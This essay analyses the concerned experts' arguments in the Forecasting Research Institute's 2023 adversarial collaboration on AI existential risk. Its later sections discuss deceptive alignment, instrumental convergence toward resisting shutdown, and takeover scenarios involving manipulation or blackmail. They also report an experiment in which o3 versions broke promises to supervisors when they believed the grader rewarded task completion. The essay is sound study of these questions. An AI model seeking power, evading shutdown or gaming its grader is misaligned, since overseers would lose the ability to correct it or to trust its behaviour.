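# The Concerned Experts' Case in the Forecasting Research Institute's Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk

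## How the study was set up and who took part

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, 22 people with differing views on the danger from artificial intelligence tried to work out why they disagreed. The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The eleven participants in the concerned group thought AI was fairly likely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, with a median estimate of 25% at the start. The eleven in the skeptic group, nine of them superforecasters, thought this very unlikely, with a median of 0.10%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

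A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The term comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the report's authors, helped to run. Questions in such tournaments are mostly geopolitical and close fairly soon. In the project that compared superforecasters with other entrants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Superforecasters typically start from a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past. To forecast whether a country will have a coup next year, for instance, they would first count how many comparable countries have a coup in an average year, then adjust for the news. How well this habit carries over to questions about the year 2100 is unknown, since most of the evidence on human forecasting covers horizons of two years or less, as Rosenberg and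 colleagues acknowledge.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find what evidence would change their minds. Often a neutral umpire enforces the rules, which require each side to describe the other's view fairly and both sides to agree in advance on what data would change their views. Outright conversions are uncommon. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and about 41% said it was complicated.

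### The 2022 tournament and its critics

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had already brought experts and superforecasters together once, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI designed the process to encourage both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, explained the motive in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that policy debates about AI already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but that hardly anyone in them states the number they start from.

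The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

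Track records so far don't show whether the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the experts' 3% deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by then, on which the two groups scored almost identically. Both underestimated AI. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The experts' better result on these benchmarks is not a reason to favor their 3%, because participants' short-run accuracy had no significant correlation with their views of the long-run risks.

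Readers of the 2022 results offered several explanations for the deadlock. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other topics was too little time for even a smart person to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody on the expert side with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within the teams had declined over the months. Other readers suspected that the experts had spent too long among people who shared their worldview.

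All of these complaints imply that if the two sides had more time, better opponents and a format that forced them to listen, their estimates should converge. FRI designed the 2023 study partly to test that. It kept the group small and left out risks other than AI.

### The question, and what it leaves out

Everyone forecast the same thing: "By 2100, will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" The study's definition of existential catastrophe has two branches.

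- Humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity suffers an "unrecoverable collapse", beginning before 2100, in which for at least a million years without a break either world GDP stays under $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stays below 1 million.

The study counts AI as the cause of a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of researchers from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization that funded the study, believe the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. This is a definition rather than a workable procedure, since no panel could meet after an extinction. The definition is broad enough to include both a plague that terrorists could only have designed with advanced AI and a catastrophe caused by a machine acting on its own. However, if all humans chose to give up their bodies and become digital entities, that would not count as a catastrophe.

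The threshold for collapse is very high. One skeptic worked out during the study that a GDP under $1 trillion means an economy more than 99% smaller than today's, and took this to imply that at least about 85% of the population would die. But the same skeptic had at first overlooked that a disaster before 2100 would also count if it made extinction nearly certain by 2120 or 2220, even if some people were still alive in 2100.

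The definition's omissions matter more for the concerned side. If AI systems permanently took control of every government and army in 2060 but kept a few billion people fed and housed, with no say over their own future, many people who worry about AI would call that a catastrophe. In this study, it would resolve as "no". The concerned forecaster with the highest estimate tentatively put 10% on an AI takeover that does not end in extinction, perhaps because the AI would need time to use up the Earth's resources, or because it might keep humans around to trade with distant aliens. None of that 10% is included in the headline figure. The concerned group's estimates cover only extinction or something close to it, so they should not be read as the probability its members gave to humans losing control.

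### Recruitment

All eleven skeptics came from the 2022 tournament. FRI picked people who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and who had impressed the research team or other entrants with their written reasoning and willingness to collaborate. Two were domain experts and nine were superforecasters. "Skeptic" is a slightly unfair name for some of them, since several described themselves as worried about AI, and one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

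For the concerned group, FRI looked for people who it expected would put the risk above 10% and who could explain why. It began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, including people from the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Open Philanthropy staff had recommended or approved the domain experts who joined the group. Several members also had good public records on short-run forecasting questions, so forecasting experience alone does not separate the two camps.

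FRI's guesses about participants' views were roughly right, with some exceptions. Two members of the concerned group gave initial forecasts below 10%, at 9% and 4%. Two skeptics started above 1%, at 1.5% and 3%, so the most worried skeptic was one percentage point below the least worried member of the concerned group.

FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them reflects how they were selected. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert's figure for extinction was about eight times the median superforecaster's. In 2023, the concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics', on a question that covered collapse as well as extinction. The larger ratio is not evidence that experts and forecasters had moved further apart, and the concerned group's median of 25% does not represent what AI experts in general believe. The sample can show how people with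 opposed views argue and whether they change their minds, but it provides very little evidence of how common either view is.

Open Philanthropy paid for the study, vetted much of the concerned side, recommended reading for the skeptics and supplied one of the guest experts. Its involvement partly answers McCluskey's complaint, because an organization that knew the case for AI risk well could choose people who would argue it well. But it also narrowed the sample, because researchers who fear AI for reasons that people in Open Philanthropy's circles find unpersuasive were less likely to be included.

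The report uses aliases in place of participants' names. Skeptics have aliases beginning with A to K (Blake, Flint, Gus), and concerned experts have aliases beginning with P to Z (Riley, Stella, Wesley).

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI first asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on existential risk from AI. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had no equivalent preparation in the skeptics' arguments. This makes sense as a response to Scott Alexander's worry about superforecasters who had never encountered the arguments for concern, but it means the study tests the skeptics' openness to persuasion better than the concerned group's.

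Most of the debate took place in writing on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in a few times when the tone turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one member of the opposing group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. In this study, a crux is a question whose answer is expected to change someone's estimate of the risk by 2100, and it is usually one that will be settled by 2030. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator.

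The participants and FRI came up with roughly 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the team took about 11 of the most promising, turned them quickly into proper forecasting questions and asked everyone for a "flash" forecast, which was supposed to take ten minutes. That made 33 in all. Four questions went on to a longer treatment of about an hour each, with written reasons:

- whether AI will cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030
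- whether the US government will adopt at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by the end of 2030
- whether an evaluation group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown
- whether world GDP will jump to 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070, the one question of the four with a distant deadline

For each crux a participant supplied the probability of the crux, P(C), and the probability of existential catastrophe if the crux came true, P(U|C). FRI already had the participant's overall estimate, P(U), and could work out the missing piece, the probability of catastrophe if the crux did not come true, from the identity

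P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U|not C).

This also exposes mistakes. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 1%, gives a crux a 10% chance, and says the risk would be 50% if it happened. Those forecasts contradict each other, because a 10% chance of a 50% risk already contributes 5% to the overall risk. FRI sent such answers back for revision. After that, it discarded 13 of the 647 sets of forecasts, six because they were still contradictory and seven because they implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

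The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants for three to ten hours a week, or about 24 to 80 hours over the whole project, and paid them by the hour up to the weekly maximum. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Extra reading and the expert sessions account for part of the difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and on writing out their reasons. In its summary of the study, FRI noted that the skeptics were also more likely to meet deadlines, and wondered whether they were more conscientious.

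### Did they understand each other?

At the end, FRI asked all participants to name the three best arguments for their own side and for the other. It then compared the arguments each group gave for itself with those its opponents gave on its behalf. The lists matched well. For example, both groups reported that the skeptics think killing every last human is very hard, and that the concerned think alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) is a hard technical problem. Blake, a skeptic, also captured the tone of the concerned when writing on their behalf: "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument".

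Each group's account of the other's case differed in places from the case the other group made. The concerned group's list of its own arguments begins with the claim that human survival would require many things to go right. A commenter on the FRI summary pointed out that the skeptics' version of the concerned case omits this claim. The concerned group seldom argued from precaution, the idea that possible disasters call for great care even when they are unlikely, but the skeptics were much more inclined to attribute this argument to them. FRI's list of the arguments the concerned group attributed to the skeptics does not include the skeptics' view that 2100 is too soon.

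The test was also fairly easy to pass, because FRI's researchers judged the match themselves and participants only had to name arguments they had been hearing for eight weeks. The researchers did not ask participants during the project whether they felt understood, but did ask how satisfied they were with the other group. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

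Rosenberg and colleagues are inconsistent about how strongly the study shows that poor engagement, weak participants and misunderstanding do not explain the disagreement. They call the evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, without offering any further result. "Moderate" seems right for the study as a whole, particularly as they concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. The evidence is stronger against Scott Alexander's specific suspicion, since the skeptics did the reading, questioned the experts, put in a median of 80 hours and could restate most of the experts' case. It is weaker against the opposite suspicion, that the experts had never properly listened to the skeptics, because the concerned group had no reading list and put in less than half the time.

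## Base rates, long chains of events and the pace of change

The concerned experts had to answer skeptics who tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make the end of humanity within 77 years very surprising. The skeptics also thought that extinction needs many separate things to go wrong, and in the closing survey three of them named this as their main disagreement with the other side. Blake added that theories about the future seldom turn out to be right, citing the "population bomb", the panic over Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug. Blake also listed nuclear war, but admitted that it was too early to judge that one. Y2K is an awkward example because programmers spent years fixing the bug beforehand.

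A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The concerned experts objected that no such set fits AI. Pascal thought base rates would be of little help if AI could make the world economy grow by 15% a year. Wesley argued that different reference classes point to different starting probabilities, so nobody should start out extremely confident. The starting probability of disaster is close to zero if AI belongs with technologies people once feared, but the precedents are much worse if it belongs with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and all other *Homo* species are extinct.

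If a hypothetical forecaster gives 90% weight to a reference class that implies a 0.1% risk and 10% weight to one that implies a 50% risk, the combined estimate is about 5%. To get close to 0.1%, the forecaster would have to give the second class almost no weight. Wesley's argument is therefore a good one against the skeptics' lowest figures, but it does not justify an estimate of 25% without a reason to give the species comparison a lot of weight.

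That comparison is also less grim than it first looks, because most species have survived the arrival of humans. Rosenberg and colleagues report that one concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species went extinct once humans arose. But we can't tell from a count of past extinctions whether people would be more like mammoths, which died out, or ants, which survived.

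Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about who carries the burden of proof. One commenter pointed out that nobody has ever built an AI that matches humans across the board, or supply chains that can run without people. Skeptics can point to this history, but anyone predicting a break with it has to supply a theory, so the commenter thought the concerned group relied on theory because its position required it, not because it preferred theory. Another commenter accepted this explanation but objected that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

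### Default success and default failure

Teshi, a concerned participant, offered an explanation for why the two sides' numbers differ so much. Skeptics list the events that would all have to happen for humanity to go extinct, then multiply their probabilities. Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning, because humanity survives unless every event on the list occurs. Many concerned people instead use "default-failure" reasoning, listing the things that would all have to happen for humanity to survive and multiplying those probabilities.

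The following numbers are invented. A skeptic names five steps on the way to extinction and gives each a 25% chance:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.001, or a 0.1% chance of extinction.

A concerned forecaster names three conditions for survival and gives each a 90% chance:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, or a 27% chance of catastrophe.

Neither forecaster has said anything extreme about any single step, yet their answers are close to the real starting medians of 0.10% and 25%.

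The number of steps has a large effect on the forecast. If catastrophe requires ten steps, a forecaster who knows nothing about any of them and gives each a 50% chance will put the risk at 0.1%, and so be almost certain that humanity survives. If survival instead requires ten conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met, the risk of catastrophe is 65%.

Multiplying is only valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps,

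P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose the first of the skeptic's five steps has a 25% chance, but each later step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have occurred. This is plausible if, for example, an AI that has escaped human control is more likely to get hold of weapons. The product is 6%, sixty times the original answer. The same correction can also support the optimist's case. If a world that meets the first survival condition has a 99% chance of meeting each of the others, the risk of catastrophe falls from 27% to 12%.

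A chain of steps to extinction also leaves out any other route to it, and a list of survival conditions may include unnecessary ones. If done properly, the two methods must agree, because the probabilities of extinction and survival add up to 100%. When they give 0.1% and 27%, at least one list contains a mistake, and finding it requires justifying each step individually.

Some skeptics did try estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. One, who had been giving a 0.2% risk, worked through a series of such steps from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and got about a hundredth of that figure. The skeptic did not fully trust this result and settled on 0.1%, explaining that they had been "hedging up", partly because the date was too far off to have any idea what would happen.

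### Wesley and Blake on complexity

Wesley and Blake argued about these starting assumptions in one of the recorded calls. Wesley compared the situation to a car whose accelerator is stuck and whose engine keeps getting more powerful. Someone who forecasts from the past will predict no crash because there hasn't been one yet, but the driver's reactions can't speed up with the car. Blake granted that the car might well crash, but doubted that anyone could say it would crash "between mile marker 1 and 1.1". The deadline of 2100 is about one human lifetime away, and Blake suspected that people focus on that period because it is their own lifetime.

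Wesley could not see how Blake got to a risk of one in a thousand. Blake thought AI capable of causing extinction might arrive this century, and did not know whether people would invent adequate safeguards in time. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of the probability for "a million things I haven't even thought of", and Blake said this was maybe a fair description. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley wanted to know why humans should end up fine in 99% of the outcomes nobody can predict, since most random rearrangements of the atoms in the universe contain no living humans.

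Blake had no direct answer to this during the call, but a partial one is possible. The future grows out of a present in which eight billion people want to stay alive, so it isn't a random rearrangement of atoms, and humanity has survived many surprises. Wesley's example proves too much, because the same reasoning implies that everyone will be dead tomorrow. However, humanity didn't share the world with anything more intelligent than itself during those surprises, so its record is weaker evidence about AI than it would be about, say, a new disease.

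Earlier in the call, Wesley had asked whether Blake would still base a forecast on how hard humans are to kill if a far more intelligent alien species appeared on Earth and needed a different atmosphere because oxygen was poisonous to it. A yes would mean that they disagreed about human resilience, and a no would mean that they disagreed about whether AI would be like the aliens. Blake never chose between the two, saying only that neither scenario could be ruled out.

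Wesley's question about aliens was a good one, but the comparison assumes a lot. The aliens arrive all at once, with their abilities complete and needs that conflict with ours, whereas people are building AI in stages, from human data, and can change course along the way. Wesley also left Blake's point about timing mostly unanswered, and said they were "not particularly wedded to the century thing", although the study's question was about this century.

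### Whether killing everyone stays hard

Blake's second reason for a low estimate, shared by many other skeptics, was that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 reachable only by air or sea. Ike pointed out that about three quarters of Papua New Guinea's population live in rural areas at subsistence level, and that their survival alone would leave more than 7 million people alive. Gus thought it was easy to come up with a way to cause extinction but much harder to carry it out before anyone could respond. Kim argued that an AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity would have little need to, while one that felt threatened by humans would be more likely to fail.

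The concerned side replied that these obstacles apply to today's world. Pascal imagined an AI that first makes itself popular and supports changes that leave few people living out of reach, then strikes years later. Riley expected that a very advanced civilization would need only something like a small laboratory to cause extinction. Vincent thought an AI could cause extinction without being superhuman at most things, if it could break into computers and manipulate people into releasing dangerous pathogens. Ume argued that humans' failure to think of a workable method is little comfort, because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would think of methods that humans can't.

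Ume's point is fair, but it would apply to any feat, so it can't be used to estimate a probability. Pascal more usefully asked Flint and Claire whether they would change their minds if an AI could kill everyone using less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said yes, and Claire thought it might matter, since people leave most ants alone but might not if getting rid of them took so few resources. Pascal thought killing everyone was unlikely to take so small a share if AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, to about 66 times its present size, without radically new technology. At 30% a year, which would make the economy about 2,600 times larger, Pascal thought it fairly likely. So the difficulty of killing everyone depends largely on how powerful AI becomes and how soon.

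The difficulty of killing the last survivors also explains less of the disagreement than the skeptics' emphasis on it suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which could happen even if remote towns survived. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median skeptic 1%. This gap of 31 percentage points is wider than the initial gap of about 25 on existential catastrophe, but the ratio is smaller, 32 to 1 instead of 250 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every tenfold difference as equal, the difficulty of killing the last survivors accounts for a little over a third of the disagreement.

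### When AI would take over

The two groups gave similar probabilities that powerful AI, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would exist by 2100. The median was 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

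The skeptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay:

- The last few percent of tasks may be the hardest to automate, as with self-driving cars, so many important jobs would still need people.
- Physical skill may come much later than reasoning. Power over the physical world would require robots, and Ash, who knew how hard it is to keep machines running, doubted that robotics would advance fast enough.
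- New technology takes a long time to spread. Blake noted that old technology often persists because people are attached to it.
- Owners may not deploy powerful AI widely, whether because of cost or because societies decide against it. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, against 4% for the median concerned participant.

Quentin, on the concerned side, doubted that an AI would need robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. But Quentin and Zoe both thought one of the skeptics' best arguments was that bringing AI into the economy would be slow.

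Kim and Xander disagreed about whether AI would speed up its own development. Kim, a skeptic, said that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive growth. Trucks carry truck parts, for example, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Kim added that AI companies could already hire far more talented people than they do, which suggests that a lack of talent is not what limits them. Xander replied that the supply of people inventing things has historically been the main limit on growth, and that a company can copy a digital researcher far faster than humans can raise and train a new one. Xander also argued that companies would use many more researchers if digital ones cost a small fraction of what humans do. Dean, another skeptic, answered that the copies need data centers and chips, which take years to build.

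Dean's objection is convincing on a timescale of months, but much less so on one of centuries. None of the delays on the skeptics' list would obviously take 350 years. The "never" answers push the skeptics' median later, so 2450 is better read as "not for a very long time" than as a forecast of that year. Rosenberg and colleagues list the reasons for this gap as a question for further research.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including human extinction caused by AI, the human population falling by more than half, and typical human well-being dropping below 4 on a 10-point scale.

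| At least one of the bad outcomes occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put a 40% chance on something in the set happening, and the skeptics 30%. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40% instead, because medians of separate answers need not be consistent.) Much of the disagreement is therefore about when these outcomes might happen. James said that his or her view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

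The table does not show that the two groups agree about extinction, however. In the more detailed questions about the years before 2100, the skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to only 0.06%. Nearly all of their 7.6% comes from outcomes that people would survive, such as a surveillance dystopia, which they considered more likely than the concerned group did. The survey did not break down the later centuries this way, so the extinction share of the skeptics' 30% is unknown.

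### Forecasts of AI progress since then

If the skeptics' main assumption is that change comes slowly, their record on AI since 2022 counts against it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. The tournament's later scoring showed that both groups also underestimated progress on four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more.

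More recent forecasts have also been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but models had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but is open in the review about making mistaken forecasts too.

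Superforecasters badly misjudged how fast AI would gain new abilities, but forecasts about the economy did much better. Most forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. This is roughly what Ash and Blake would have predicted, and the view that the world would change slowly in response to AI has held up so far.

One of the study's questions shows why the first mistake doesn't settle the argument about extinction. Participants estimated the chance that AI would solve one of a short list of famous open mathematics problems by 2030. The skeptics' median was 20%, and the concerned group's was 10%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a problem on that list, the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. But neither group had thought such a result would reveal much about whether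 AI would kill everyone. In 2023 the skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and 23.75% if it didn't.

Fast progress should still matter to the skeptics, because much of their case depends on timing. If it moved a quarter (another invented number) of the risk they see after 2100 into this century, their estimate for the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 would roughly double, from 7.6% to 15.6%. But if the mix of outcomes stayed the same, their estimate for extinction would still be far below 1%. To get close to the concerned group's figure, they would also have to accept that a powerful AI is likely to have goals incompatible with human survival, and that people would fail to stop it.

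## Unsolved alignment, power-seeking and competition

The concerned group argued that a powerful AI might have unintended goals, because nobody has solved alignment, and that people might fail to stop it. A capable system with such goals would probably seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. The group also argued that competition would push companies and governments to deploy such systems before anyone had solved these problems.

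### Why alignment might stay unsolved

Stella first cited the field's track record. Many very competent people had worked on AI safety by 2023, and in Stella's view they had made very limited progress, which suggests the problem is hard. But the record was short, and researchers had only weak systems to study. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If so, the lack of progress by 2023 is only weak evidence that the problem will stay unsolved.

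Stella also doubted that good behavior in training proves much. A person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. Similarly, an AI trained on human data might imitate human behavior through a quite different internal process, then do something unintended in a new situation. In one version of this, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, the system remains capable but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from earlier research in which a game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead.

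The skeptics expected human data to do more than teach AI systems to imitate people. One thought that AI systems would "grow up" inside the human value system, because developers would build each generation on earlier ones and train it with pro-human goals and restrictions. Eve pointed to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score well. Developers can check a random sample of highly scored answers for signs that the model is pursuing the wrong objective. Eve called it "fantastical" that an ordinary language model could hide an aim until deployment, since it would have to manipulate its own training to preserve that aim.

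Wesley answered that an AI may model accurately what people want and still not have it as a goal. Eve's inspection would catch a model that gives bad answers but miss one that gives good answers for the wrong reason.

Højmark and colleagues tested for this in 2026. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

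| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. This supports Stella, because a model whose objective is honesty and a model whose objective is the grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. It also weakens Eve's argument that developers could find a wrong objective by reading samples. More of the same training may not help, since Højmark and colleagues found that the tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training.

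The 9% figure gives the skeptics some support, however, because the late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Whoever controlled the grading could therefore still steer it. The experiments also covered only coding environments and a model without safety training, so they do not show how often released models behave this way.

### Wesley's estimate

In the call with Blake, Wesley attributed about 95% of the risk to two unsolved problems. One is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI reliably even when its work is too difficult or too extensive for people to check themselves. The other is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training and testing because this serves some other aim, then behaves differently once it is deployed. (The o3 experiment does not show deceptive alignment, because the method can't distinguish a model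 that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.)

Wesley thought humanity would be fine if researchers solved both problems. If they didn't, Wesley put the chances at about 50/50, since people might simply get lucky. On that figure,

risk of catastrophe ≥ P(dangerous AI arrives with the problems unsolved) × 0.5.

To keep the total at 0.1%, the figure Blake gave in the call, the chance of dangerous AI arriving with the problems unsolved can be at most 0.2%, or one in 500. (The tables that Rosenberg and colleagues published list Blake at 0.20%, which would raise the limit to one in 250.)

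Blake clearly did not think the chance was that small. Current safeguards did not look sufficient to Blake, who suspected that the effort to invent better ones would be "haphazard and partially effective". In a separate forum discussion, Blake said that AI able to build extinction-level technology would "probably not" arrive this century. Suppose "probably not" means a 20% chance that it does, and that the chance of adequate safeguards is one half. Both numbers are invented, but they fit Blake's words. Wesley's 50/50 then gives

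0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or a 5% risk.

To get from there to 0.1%, Blake would have to think that humanity survives in 99% of the cases where dangerous AI arrives without adequate safeguards. Blake's low forecast must therefore depend on rejecting the 50/50 odds.

There are reasonable grounds for rejecting Wesley's number. Wesley didn't explain how it was derived, and "fine" is vaguer than the study's definition of existential catastrophe. People could avoid a catastrophe under that definition and still lose control of their future. Killing everyone before 2100 would also be difficult, which would raise the odds of survival.

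The estimate is just as important to the concerned side. If 95% of a 25% risk comes from the two unsolved problems, and failing to solve them means a 50% chance of catastrophe, then the chance of dangerous AI arriving with them unsolved is about 48%. Raising humanity's chance of surviving that situation from 50% to 90% would reduce the risk from this route to about 5%, removing most of the concerned group's estimate without any change in their views about how hard alignment is.

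Wesley's two cases also leave out the one Blake expected, in which safeguards partly work. James thought that AI experts underrated guardrails that were very good but not perfect. How good they need to be depends on how long they have to last. A guardrail with a 99.9% chance of preventing a serious failure each year has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in 50 years. That would be alarming if one failure would end humanity, but much less so if people could usually contain the damage and repair the guardrail.

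Answers to one of the study's forecasting questions suggest that many skeptics shared Blake's view that survival doesn't depend on solving alignment. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. If that happened, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, but the median skeptic's would not change. Distrust may partly explain the skeptics' response, since a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide whether the solution counted.

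### Why different goals might lead to power-seeking

An AI that lacks the intended goals is dangerous only if the goals it has instead lead to harm. The concerned group expected harm because of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. When Blake suggested that a superintelligence might prefer to explore the mysteries of the universe or create beauty, a moderator pointed out that both would take energy.

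In the classic example, an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible turns the whole Earth into them. Eve posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, an AI technical lead at the Russian company Yandex, arguing that no competent engineer would set such a goal. A realistic goal, he argued, would be to make many paper clips quickly on a limited budget, with little or no reward for exceeding the target. Making a quadrillion paper clips in a year would then score worse than making a billion in six months. He accepted that a badly designed system of this kind might steal, evade taxes or even injure people, but thought it would have no reason to take over the world.

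Stella and Wesley replied that an AI with a limited goal can still have reason to seek power. Suppose an AI has to make exactly 1,000 paper clips and gets nothing for making more. Its ordinary plan has a 99% chance of success. If it also acquires a spare factory and prevents anyone from switching it off, the chance rises to 99.9%. An AI that maximizes only its chance of success will take the extra steps.

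A penalty for using resources can solve the problem in this example. If the penalty for building the spare factory and interfering with the switch outweighs the value of the extra 0.9 percentage points, the AI will stick to the ordinary plan. But the penalty has to cover every form of control that the AI might find useful, including those its designers haven't thought of. Stella considered it quite hard to design a limited goal that doesn't create an incentive to seek power, and Plakhov concedes in an essay that writing down the limits is about as difficult as writing down the goal.

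Wesley also cited a mathematical paper by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. To see the basic idea, imagine that an AI could bring about ten different outcomes, one by letting people switch it off and nine by staying on. If every ranking of the ten is equally likely, there is a 90% chance that the AI's top-ranked outcome requires staying on, even though survival is not one of its goals. The paper's results extend to agents that accept any plan that is good enough, and to agents that choose at random among the best plans.

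Eve objected that the behavior amounted to shortcuts that make a system perform worse. Dean gave the example of programs that play Mario by standing still, because that is the easiest way to avoid losing points. This is a fair description of many failures in weak systems. Wesley thought the same reasoning becomes dangerous in a much more powerful system, and that this requires "no infinities". The mathematics shows why staying on would serve many goals, but it doesn't show that training produces goals at random or that an AI would kill people to stay on, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

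The skeptics had several further reasons to doubt that power-seeking would lead to extinction:

- Gus and Blake thought that harmful goals were a small part of all the possible ones. An AI might spend eternity doing mathematics, and Blake imagined it needing only a quiet space and a few solar panels.
- Indifference is not hostility. People dislike cockroaches, Blake observed, but nobody tries to hunt down every last one.
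- Violence is costly. Ash noted that animal predators choose their targets carefully because fighting is risky, and Blake added that an AI wouldn't have to defeat humanity in order to use it.
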